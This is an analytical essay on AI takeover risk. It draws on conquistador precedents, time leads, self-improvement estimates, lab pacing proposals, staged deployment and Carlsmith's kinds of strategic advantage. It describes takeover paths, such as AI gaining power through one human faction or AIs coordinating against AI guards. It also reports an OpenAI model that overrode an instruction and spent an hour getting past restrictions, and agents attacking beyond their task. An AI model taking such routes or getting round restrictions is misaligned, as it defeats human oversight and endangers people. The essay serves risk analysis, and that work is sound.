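Small forces have sometimes defeated much larger societies on their home ground. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* describes three cases from the early 1500s. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who is not a historian, wrote it to refute the idea that an AI would need more power than everyone else combined to take over the world.

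Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés entered the city as a visitor, took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until a revolt drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, and took the city.

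Francisco Pizarro reached the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He met the emperor under a promise of peace, seized him, and gave orders through him. After killing him, Pizarro allied with some Inca generals and ruled through puppet emperors. One of them, Manco Inca, rebelled and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but failed to retake the capital. Spain did not fully dominate the region until 1572.

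Afonso de Albuquerque set out to give Portugal control of Indian Ocean trade by capturing the main ports. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and some of his opponents had more cannons than he did. His assault on Aden failed in 1513, and the Portuguese never closed the Red Sea route to their rivals, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in writing that Albuquerque had completed the plan by then. Even so, a small country had taken several of the most important ports in a far richer region.

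Disease is the best-known rival explanation. The historian Alfred Crosby and the geographer Jared Diamond emphasised that Europeans brought smallpox and other infections to people with no immunity. Kokotajlo replies that smallpox reached the Aztecs only with a second Spanish expedition, in 1520, that it also killed Cortés's allies, and that a huge army still defended the capital. This is a reasonable answer about the battle, although smallpox also killed the hostage emperor's successor. In Peru the epidemic mattered earlier. Before studying the case in detail, Kokotajlo predicted in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that it had mainly reduced the number of native troops and helped start the civil war.

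The argument that disease mattered is stronger for keeping control than for gaining it. Kokotajlo accepts that epidemics later reduced native populations so far that they could not compete with the settlers who kept arriving. Afonso had no such help from disease, and Portugal held ports and forts in Asia rather than the great empires around them. Because control has to last, a precedent that depends on a later catastrophe among the losers is less worrying than it first looks.

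Weapons clearly helped the conquistadors, but the advantage was limited. Kokotajlo says in his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that the Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, that they fought mostly with swords, and that many of them exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and nearly as good. He had guessed beforehand that armour and horses mattered most and guns least. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. He also credits the Spaniards' experience, since Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

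Local allies best explain how so few Spaniards defeated the Aztecs. Only about one in a hundred soldiers in the final attack on Tenochtitlan was Spanish. A reader of the talk, citing Matthew Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, notes that many hostile native peoples were themselves looking for allies against the strongest local power. The Tlaxcalans, for example, had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. The conquerors' accounts tend to hide this. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and native people as childlike, which left little room for native leaders with their own plans.

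The 500 Spaniards joined one side of an existing conflict rather than defeating millions by themselves. They ended up in charge of the winning coalition and later betrayed it. The same reader of Kokotajlo's talk adds that they left most native power structures in place for years, worked through local nobles and took over the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. The Aztec empire's institutions thus became a resource for its conquerors. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might gain power in a similar way, by advising one human faction that defeats the others and gradually comes to depend on the AI.

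The precedents therefore weaken any argument based only on the number of humans. Eight billion people can obstruct an AI only if they act together, and governments that distrust one another may each see AI as their protection against the others.

But the AI case differs from these conquests in important ways. The conquerors had practised on other societies and the Aztecs had never met Europeans, whereas with AI, humans are the ones who can practise beforehand. Kokotajlo thinks that superior intelligence might replace experience. That is possible, but these cases don't support it, because neither side was more intelligent. Cortés also did not depend on Aztec machinery to stay alive, unlike an AI that runs on human machinery. A society that knows what is coming can also respond. In the 1850s, Japan faced much better armed Western fleets and had seen what happened to China. It rebuilt its army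 and industry within a few decades and stayed independent.

Three successes also don't show how often such attempts succeed. Kokotajlo estimates that six to twelve other expeditions wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. He argues that they don't count as failed conquests, because there were no other empires like the Aztecs and Incas to conquer. That is a fair reply, but it leaves very few cases. They show that a large lead in numbers and territory doesn't guarantee control, but there are too few of them to usefully estimate the probability of losing it.

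### Surviving and staying in control

Human numbers are a better defence against extinction than against losing power. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American research organisation, studied extinction separately from loss of power in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Their hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to refute it by examining nuclear war, disease and deliberate damage to the climate. For each, they asked what it would take to kill everyone, given how numerous, dispersed and adaptable people are.

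They could neither show that AI would definitely create an extinction threat in any of the three cases nor rule it out. They found that an AI would need to have extinction as its aim, gain control of important physical systems, persuade or deceive people into helping it without detecting the plan, and keep itself running without human maintenance. The need for maintenance makes human workers a useful safeguard, because an AI that killed the people who supplied its electricity and spare parts would destroy itself too, unless machines could already do their jobs.

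The Sienickis' failure-mode analysis, from October 2026, covers a wider range of outcomes. They distinguish human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may remain alive and even prosperous but can no longer influence the long-term future. They divide each path to these outcomes into stages, such as a first failure, its spread and the failure of attempts to stop it, and ask what could block each one. Evidence for one stage does not establish the others. Even if AI caused a financial collapse or regional war, anyone arguing that extinction would follow must also explain why nobody would intervene successfully, adapt or survive elsewhere.

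They describe the "capability-control gap" as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

where C_AI is what AI systems can do at time t that has important consequences, and C_control is the combined ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever the first grows faster than the second. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives no way to measure either quantity on a common scale, and the Sienickis warn that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since people may have begun with a large margin. They estimate no probability of extinction. Their central claim is that a catastrophe would not require a hostile or conscious machine, because misuse, careless organisations and competition could also cause one.

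Neither study tests whether humans would keep control of a superhuman AI. RAND found that it would be extremely difficult to kill everyone, but people could survive and still lose every important decision. The workers who keep an AI running could also continue to do so after losing any say in what it did. Similarly, more than a million people in Mexico still speak Nahuatl, the Aztecs' language, but the Aztec Empire's rulers never regained power after 1521.

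## How long a lead in time lasts and what it can be spent on

Armies, courts and parliaments can restrain an AI only if they act in time, and they tend to be slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to greet another tree. Humanity's lead is the time left before someone builds a superhuman AI. A single developer may also have a lead over its rivals, which it could use to make a dangerous system safer before anyone else has one. How useful a month of either lead is depends on how fast AI works and improves.

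### What a fifty-fold speed advantage is worth

Suppose an AI thinks as well as a good researcher but 50 times faster, like the company in Aguirre's analogy of the slow chief executive. It would do a year of the researcher's thinking in about a week.

Few projects consist only of thinking. If a tenth of the work has to wait for experiments or for people, the overall gain falls to

1 / (0.1 + 0.9/50) ≈ 8.5

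If a tenth of a project's time is waiting that can't be shortened, and the rest of the work goes 50 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.9/50, or about 12%, of its original time. A project that used to take a year now takes about six weeks. Computer engineers call this rule Amdahl's law. Even an infinitely fast thinker would finish only ten times sooner, because the waiting would take as long as before.

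The formula also shows that people could limit the overall gain by making more of the work wait. Doubling the share that has to wait, from 10% to 20%, would cut the gain from 8.5 to 4.6. An AI that thought 500 times faster than a person, instead of 50, would raise it only from 8.5 to 9.8. But an AI might reduce the waiting share by replacing some experiments with calculations and running others side by side.

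According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, its engineers now ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint as Claude, the company's AI model, writes more of the code. A company in this position can hire more reviewers, accept the delay or let AI review the code. Letting AI do it is probably the cheapest option, and it removes the people whose reviewing kept the process at human speed.

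### How far AI moves during a lead

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, expresses a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed half the time. METR measures task length by timing human experts on a set of software, machine-learning and computer-security tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the work is for people, not how long the model takes. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they need fewer steps.

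METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that the time horizon of the best models has doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. How much the horizon grows during a lead depends greatly on which of these rates holds.

| Doubling time | Growth in task length over 12 months | Growth over 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.6-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 131 days | 6.9-fold | 1.6-fold |
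| 4 months | 8-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 89 days | 17-fold | 2-fold |

The slowest trend has a wide margin of error. A doubling time of 207 days, for example, is well within that margin and would mean 3.4-fold growth over a year.

The table also converts a gap in capability into a lead in time. If a developer's model can handle tasks eight times longer than its nearest rival's can, the rival is three doublings behind. It would need about 19 months to match that model at the long-run pace, or about nine at the fastest pace. When AI progress speeds up, existing leads therefore get shorter in time, even if the technical gap stays the same.

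METR's newest measurements can't show which pace applies now, because its test set has too few hard tasks. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to its chart and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR timed people on just five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, METR has few failures from which to estimate its limit.

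METR's estimates were uncertain even below that ceiling. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a plausible range from 170 to 729. When METR changed the tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, although neither model had changed. The new tasks helped shorten the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. In March METR corrected a further mistake in its calculations. The long upward trend is far larger than any of these adjustments, but the difference between doubling times of 89 and 131 days is not.

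Task length is also an imperfect measure of danger. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and the agents it tested did worse on messier ones. Nobody knows what time horizon a takeover would require, or whether any such number exists. Extrapolating is also risky because, as *METR Time Horizons* argues, the pace will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, and they can't keep doing so once it takes up a sizeable part of their budgets.

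### The dispute over take-off

People have long argued about whether progress will continue at a steady pace or suddenly accelerate. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated this with the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they both wrote for. Building on Good's idea of machines that design better machines, Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to improve its own program would become better at improving it, so one project might go from unremarkable to far ahead of the whole world within weeks or even hours. Hanson thought that progress comes from many small innovations, which firms copy and trade, and that no single project was likely to outgrow everyone else. He still thought the change could be fast. In an article that year, he suggested that the world economy might one day double every month or faster.

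In 2018, Christiano made the dispute more testable by defining a slow take-off as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. He expected a slow take-off because people usually build and use a slightly worse version of a powerful technology first. Even doubling in four years would be faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

Yudkowsky's version leaves people far less time to prepare and practise than Christiano's. Hanson's main disagreement matters most for one developer's lead over another, because if improvements spread, no developer stays far ahead for long.

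The blogger Scott Alexander's 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ* shows that the time AI would take to go from average human intelligence to Einstein's depends on how far apart the two are. If an average person scores 100, Einstein scores 200, and AI gains two points a year, it would take 50 years. But evolution took about fifty million years to get from rat-like animals to chimpanzees, only about five million to get from there to humans, and no further evolution was needed to get from an average person to Einstein. This suggests that the last gap is comparatively small. If Einstein scores 100 and an average person 98, AI improving at the same rate would close the gap in one year. About five years later, it would be as far beyond Einstein as he was beyond a "village idiot".

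Alexander also gives an example of self-improvement in which an AI begins the year making a breakthrough in AI research every nine days, and each breakthrough makes it about 10% faster. The intervals shrink so quickly that by the end of March it is making one every second. This depends on each breakthrough being as easy to find as the last. If each were 10% harder than the last, the two effects would cancel and the AI would keep making one every nine days. If each were 20% harder, it would gradually slow down.

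So self-improvement produces an explosion only if AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. In 2023 Karnofsky wrote in *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* that AI might plausibly become very powerful relative to its supervisors in a short time, but that he had seen no reason to put the probability above 50%. He took seriously an analysis in which only months separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI.

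### How much AI is speeding up AI research

By September 2026 there was enough data to attempt a measurement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added researchers or chips. Their model is a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The loop sustains an acceleration if

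(return to research) × (research gain from capability) × (capability gain from algorithms) > 1

Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. They use 1 for the first term because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and estimate the third term at about 6.5. The middle term then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means a model that scores one point higher on the index must make AI research at least 15% more productive.

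Nobody has measured that gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time it was unclear whether AI saved engineers any time. In a later survey, Anthropic staff thought that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain over the same period. On this evidence, AI is speeding up its own development, but not enough to sustain an acceleration.

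The margin is less secure than it looks because both numbers are uncertain. The fourfold gain is self-reported and probably too high. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. The threshold assumes that algorithms become three times more efficient each year, but one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% per point that a fourfold gain implies. Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point is increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

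An acceleration might also stop soon after it starts, because AI may be good at improving some parts of a system and not others. Software that already runs at half its maximum possible efficiency, for example, can only get twice as fast, and then the parts that haven't improved limit further progress. Shortages of computing power or data could have the same effect. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts", and consider an acceleration in narrow skills more likely in the near term than one in all skills. A narrow acceleration is only partly reassuring for people who want to keep control, because the skills would be those with answers that are easy to check, such as programming. An AI trying to get out of a secure computer system would need programming far more than good taste in research.

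Anthropic published a more direct indicator the same month, its R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. By August 2026, 26% of the company's AI research and development was at AL4, where Claude "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. That was up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

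To build the index, Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into categories. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude then examined how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. Anthropic was using its own product to grade that product's contribution. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too large to be explained entirely by this, but the exact values should be treated with some caution.

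AI can lead a quarter of a company's research without making the company much faster. By Amdahl's law, if Claude did its 26% of the research instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, the research as a whole would go only 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Claude also helps with most of the other work, so the true gain could be larger, but Anthropic has not found a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

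The same law makes the modest gain so far a poor guide to what comes next. Automating half the work at infinite speed doubles the pace, automating 90% makes it ten times faster, and automating 99% makes it a hundred times faster. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few tasks that still need people. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) gives a similar warning for a different reason. In its model, feedback can become self-amplifying before progress visibly accelerates, and progress can be rapid without it. Governments that waited for a visible jump in capability before acting would lose part of their lead.

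Such a jump may be hard to recognise. *Over eight months of progress in two* looks at Anthropic's scores for its own models, which rose in a straight line until Mythos Preview in April 2026. Growth became 1.9 times faster if the trend changed with Opus 4.5, or 4.3 times faster if it changed one model later, with Opus 4.6. The larger number depends on the two-month interval between two models, so it could reflect one unusually good model.

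Forecasters have mostly thought a strong acceleration possible but unlikely. In August 2025 a group of experts gave a median 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would become three times as fast by 2029. Experienced forecasters gave 8%. Clark was more confident. In May 2026 he gave a 60% chance that an AI could build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

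### The lead of one developer over the others

The leading developer may be the only organisation that can study a dangerous system before others have one. Its lead was not large in early 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives ratings from a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, xAI's had 1,495, Google's had 1,494 and OpenAI's had 1,481, while the best model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had 1,424. By the Elo formula, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to OpenAI's about 53% of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61% of the time.

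Votes on single answers probably understate the differences between models that matter for research, where a model has to work for hours without going wrong. By September, the newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* described a frontier dominated by Anthropic and OpenAI that others would find hard to reach. That still leaves two companies close together, so neither can slow down without considering the other.

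Open models shorten the lead in another way. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, so anyone can run or modify the model and nobody can recall it. The research group Epoch AI estimates that these models lag the best closed ones by roughly four months. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, the best open model handles tasks half as long as the best closed one. When a closed model first becomes able to do something dangerous, the rest of the world may have about four months to prepare before people can do it using an open model with no company watching. AI Index data suggest that the gap has widened. The top closed model led the top open one by 0.5% in August 2024 and by 3.3% in March 2026.

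Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, sorts strategies by how long a lead they assume. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes them roughly as follows:

- Plan A needs strong international cooperation, which allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI improves slowly and under control.
- Plan B needs the US government to secure a lead of one to three years.
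- Plan C relies on the leading company to spend its own lead of two to nine months on the problem.
- Plan D assumes a company with little interest in the problem, where a small team does what it can with limited computing power.

A fifth, Plan E, requires even less political will than Plan D. Ranking the plans this way is useful because it separates how much time safety work needs from how much time anyone is willing to provide. Someone who believes the work takes five years must hope for Plan A, whatever they think of AI companies. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* says that even Plan C requires a responsible company to be in front, with leaders willing to make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months.

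A lead is also easy to lose and can be spent only once. If a company that is six months ahead pauses for six months, its rivals catch up, so it has to finish its safety work by then or find another way to gain time. Someone who steals the AI model can erase the lead in a day, and ordinary scientific exchange erodes it more slowly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* presents a model in which improvements that spread between organisations can make the whole industry self-amplifying even when no single organisation is, so a cautious company cannot judge the danger from its own laboratory alone.

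Anthropic had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that when several companies are about equal, a pause by one does little except put a possibly less careful company in front. That may well be true of each company separately, but if they all follow this rule and none has a significant lead, none will pause. Companies that are nearly level could still stop together without losing their places, provided each could check that the others had stopped.

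### Asking for an extra year or two

In 2026, staff and leaders of AI companies began publicly asking for more time. *When AI builds itself*, published in June, called for a verifiable worldwide mechanism to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Employees of AI companies made a similar case in the letter "Pacing the Frontier". The statement that Clark reproduces in his newsletter warns of a real risk that AI's abilities will outgrow anyone's capacity to understand or control it. It asks for the option to "buy time", and notes that the world has neither the technical tools nor the institutions to deliberately slow all frontier AI development. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

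Public attention grew in September. CBS News reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A few days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had said they planned to introduce a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His two reasons were that AI had started to help build its successors and that the AI agents in the Hugging Face incident had carried out attacks beyond their task. His central claim was that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to advance alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace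 AI development*). He feared that within six to twelve months misaligned agents could build persistent networks of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei proposed slowing AI progress rather than halting it. He wanted outside evaluators to work permanently inside each company with the same access as employees, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally an agreement that included China. If every leading developer halved its pace, progress that would have taken one year would take two, and people would gain a year. If only some of them slowed down, the others would determine when that progress arrived.

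This is why the most common objection to a slowdown is that it would benefit whoever ignored it. Amodei agrees that China would benefit in this way, and wants to preserve the American lead by restricting exports of advanced chips and protecting models from theft. But these measures also make a global agreement harder to reach. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called his proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly.

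Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump rejected a slowdown outright, dismissed fears about the technology as "a hoax" and opposed new rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that frontier AI development needed pacing, but he and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia argued that companies could pace themselves safely. This is hard to reconcile with the employees' letter, which describes pressures that no company can escape alone.

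Slowing down also has drawbacks. If AI speeds up medicine, a year's delay means that some people die who would have lived. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told CBS News that AI will need years, if not decades, to match human skills comprehensively. If he is right, a slowdown in 2026 would use up political goodwill that people might need more later.

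Some critics think Amodei asked for too little. On 30 November he published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, with principles for legislation. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* describes five central elements that Amodei regards as a minimum, including a speed limit on fully automated self-improvement. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and wrote that the right choices could make the risks very small. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence while trying to set a good example, and that the example is still woefully inadequate.

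The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made the disagreement about time explicit in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argues that making the risks very small would take a slowdown of many years, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China was determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the race.

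Neither Amodei's figure of a year or two nor Lifland's of many years is based on measurement. METR has at least tried to measure how much AI's abilities improve in a year, but no one has established how much a year of alignment research reduces the risk. Lifland's argument is stronger on one point, though. If the work takes longer than the American lead lasts, a domestic slowdown cannot provide enough time, however well companies use it.

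### Safety work that can start now and safety work that must wait

Whether a lead is long enough also depends on when the work can begin. Some of it can begin early because it doesn't depend on what the dangerous system will be like. Governments can pass laws, decide who has the authority to order a shutdown, and negotiate ways for countries to check on each other's training. Companies can secure the computers that hold their models and let evaluators in. Nearly all of this depends on how quickly people act, so a faster AI would hardly speed it up. A treaty that takes three years to negotiate would still take about that long if an AI drafted the text in a second. This work should come first, because a developer's lead of a few months is too short for it.

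Other work requires studying an AI, though not necessarily the dangerous one. Amodei describes present models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. Researchers can use them to learn how training shapes a model's aims and to develop interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. This research is most useful if the dangerous system resembles the models studied. If AI itself invents a very different kind of system during a period of rapid progress, several years of research could become much less useful within a few months.

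Other work has to wait until the system exists, at least in an early form. Its developers have to measure what it can do, find out whether their tools for reading its internal states still work on it, and correct the faults peculiar to it. Plan C reserves its two to nine months for this work. Here it may be more useful to count a lead in attempts than in months. If each correction requires two months of retraining and testing, a six-month lead allows three attempts, and smarter researchers get no more unless they can shorten the cycle.

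AI could do part of the safety research, which would let developers get more done during a lead if people could trust the results. With the 8.5-fold speedup from the earlier calculation, six months would yield a little over four years' worth of work. But the same AI could speed up capabilities research too. If both go 8.5 times faster, each step in capability comes with no more safety research than it would have without AI's help, and people have less time for each decision. A lead therefore improves safety more only if the developer shifts effort from capabilities research to safety research.

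In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave safety work about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development. Safety work made up about 12% of the research that AI itself carried out. These percentages understate the effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a new model. Still, they show that a company with a strong public commitment to safety could give safety research several times more computing power without stopping its other research entirely, even before it had a lead.

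Some decisions also have to be made before the system exists, because people may later lose the power to make them. *The Checklist*, a list of what a developer must achieve for AI to go safely, assumes that once AI transforms the world, governments will be heavily involved and the developer will already have made its most important decisions. A reader objected that such a plan should say what situation it is meant to end in, because otherwise nobody can judge whether the earlier steps lead there or whether the result is acceptable. A company that enters its few months of lead without having decided on an end state would have to choose one while testing the system and while its rivals were catching up.

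## Releasing AI in stages and learning from weaker systems

Developers can correct a model's faults only if they find them while the damage is still repairable. They mainly try to do this through staged deployment, which means building and releasing increasingly capable systems in steps, with tests and corrections between steps. Ideally, each model's failures are small enough to survive and similar enough to the next model's to be worth studying. But a model might do permanent harm before its developers finish testing it, or it might behave well at every stage because bad behaviour would have gained it nothing.

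### The steps of a staged release

For the early steps, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It reaches the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of risk with no ready precedent. In self-improvement, for example, a High model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A Critical model either does research better than people or speeds up progress to five times its 2024 pace for several months.

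Staff then run automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, because an attacker might find a way past the refusals. If they need more evidence, they can bring in experts or commission laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the results as a lower limit on the model's abilities, since people keep finding ways to make a model do more after its release. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

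A High model must have adequate safeguards before its release, and a Critical model must also have them during development. If OpenAI does not yet know which safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model, the framework commits it to halting further development until it does. Requiring safeguards during development makes sense because a model that can break out of a laboratory is dangerous even before its release.

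Once a model has passed, its developers release it to a few people, monitor it, correct the faults they find and then widen access. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the same general purpose, and OpenAI notes that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Both companies make exceptions for competition. In February 2026, Anthropic adopted an exception to pausing for when it has no significant lead. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI announces the change, judges that overall risk would not meaningfully increase and stays more protective than the rival. A careless competitor could therefore lead other companies to weaken their staged releases.

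OpenAI also hasn't set High or Critical thresholds for several abilities that bear directly on losing control: undermining safeguards, surviving and spreading without human help, and deliberately doing badly on tests. It puts these in a second tier of "Research Categories", which it studies and which may lead it to strengthen its precautions. One reason is that nobody yet knows how to measure these abilities rigorously. That is understandable, but it leaves them under looser rules than dangers that are easier to measure.

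The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. In 2025 no model had reached that level, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before one did. On 18 August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, because with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI was still deciding on its rules for Critical capabilities when its model was about to reach them.

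### What a limited release can teach

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the later steps worked. The company had given a few staff access to a model that could work on one problem for a very long time. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Once, it was told to post its results only on an internal channel, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post them openly. It followed the benchmark's instructions and spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions that blocked it.

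OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, because a sequence could be unacceptable even if each action in it looked acceptable. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions over long tasks. Training the model to remember them kept it aligned for longer, which could also help with later models. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the sessions that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged what they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited access.

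The replay is weaker evidence than the original discovery because OpenAI had designed the safeguards with those failures in mind. Still, the limited release served its purpose of exposing a serious fault while few people were using the model and someone could turn it off.

The episode also shows how developers can draw the wrong conclusions from a weaker system. The earlier models had stayed within their restrictions partly because they gave up easily, so their good record was a poor guide to how a more persistent successor would behave. Nobody knew this until the successor existed.

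### When a failure would be final

Testing and correction cannot help after a failure that nobody survives or recovers from. Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather many kinds of information from weaker systems beforehand. He thinks that with unlimited retries, they would learn within a hundred years which alignment ideas work. In his view, most of the danger comes from having to get several important things right on the first critical try, with no authority to tell them which ones.

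Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* separates this worry from some less alarming ones. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, because someone who drank a deadly poison could not learn from the mistake. People don't worry about this because the water is very unlikely to be poisoned. Having to succeed the first time is therefore frightening only if failure is reasonably likely.

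People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example. Engineers manage this by practising in lower-stakes situations that are similar enough to the real one, until they have good reason to be confident. So the worry about AI depends on a further claim, that practising on weaker or more restricted systems will be too unlike the real situation to teach people what they need to know. Carlsmith regards this claim as central but does not try to settle it.

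The first critical try may also be hard to recognise. Each successive model might have a better chance of succeeding at a takeover, for example 1%, then 5%, then 30%. There would then be no single model at which safety starts to depend on the AI's choices, and people would not know the percentages anyway.

### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith also asks whether people could avoid a first critical try altogether while still using superhuman AI. He distinguishes four ways AI systems might become able to disempower humanity, and his answer depends on which one occurs.

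An AI has a unilateral advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. To prevent this, people would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any one system, by spreading power widely and continually improving defences. Carlsmith thinks this is possible and worth working towards, though it would be hard if one AI could rapidly copy or improve itself. He counts copies as a single agent if they work towards the same outcome, so a million copies of one model might have a unilateral advantage even if no one copy did.

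A group of AIs has a coordination advantage if its members could take over by acting together and are able to coordinate. This is harder to avoid because the obvious way to restrain one powerful AI is to use others. Defending a network against a superhuman hacker might require superhuman AI guards, and if the guards and the hacker worked together, the people relying on the guards might be unable to stop them. People could depend less on AI guards by using software with verifiable properties or AI tools that do not act as agents, and they could try to stop the AIs from communicating. Carlsmith still thinks some group will probably gain this advantage eventually if development continues unabated.

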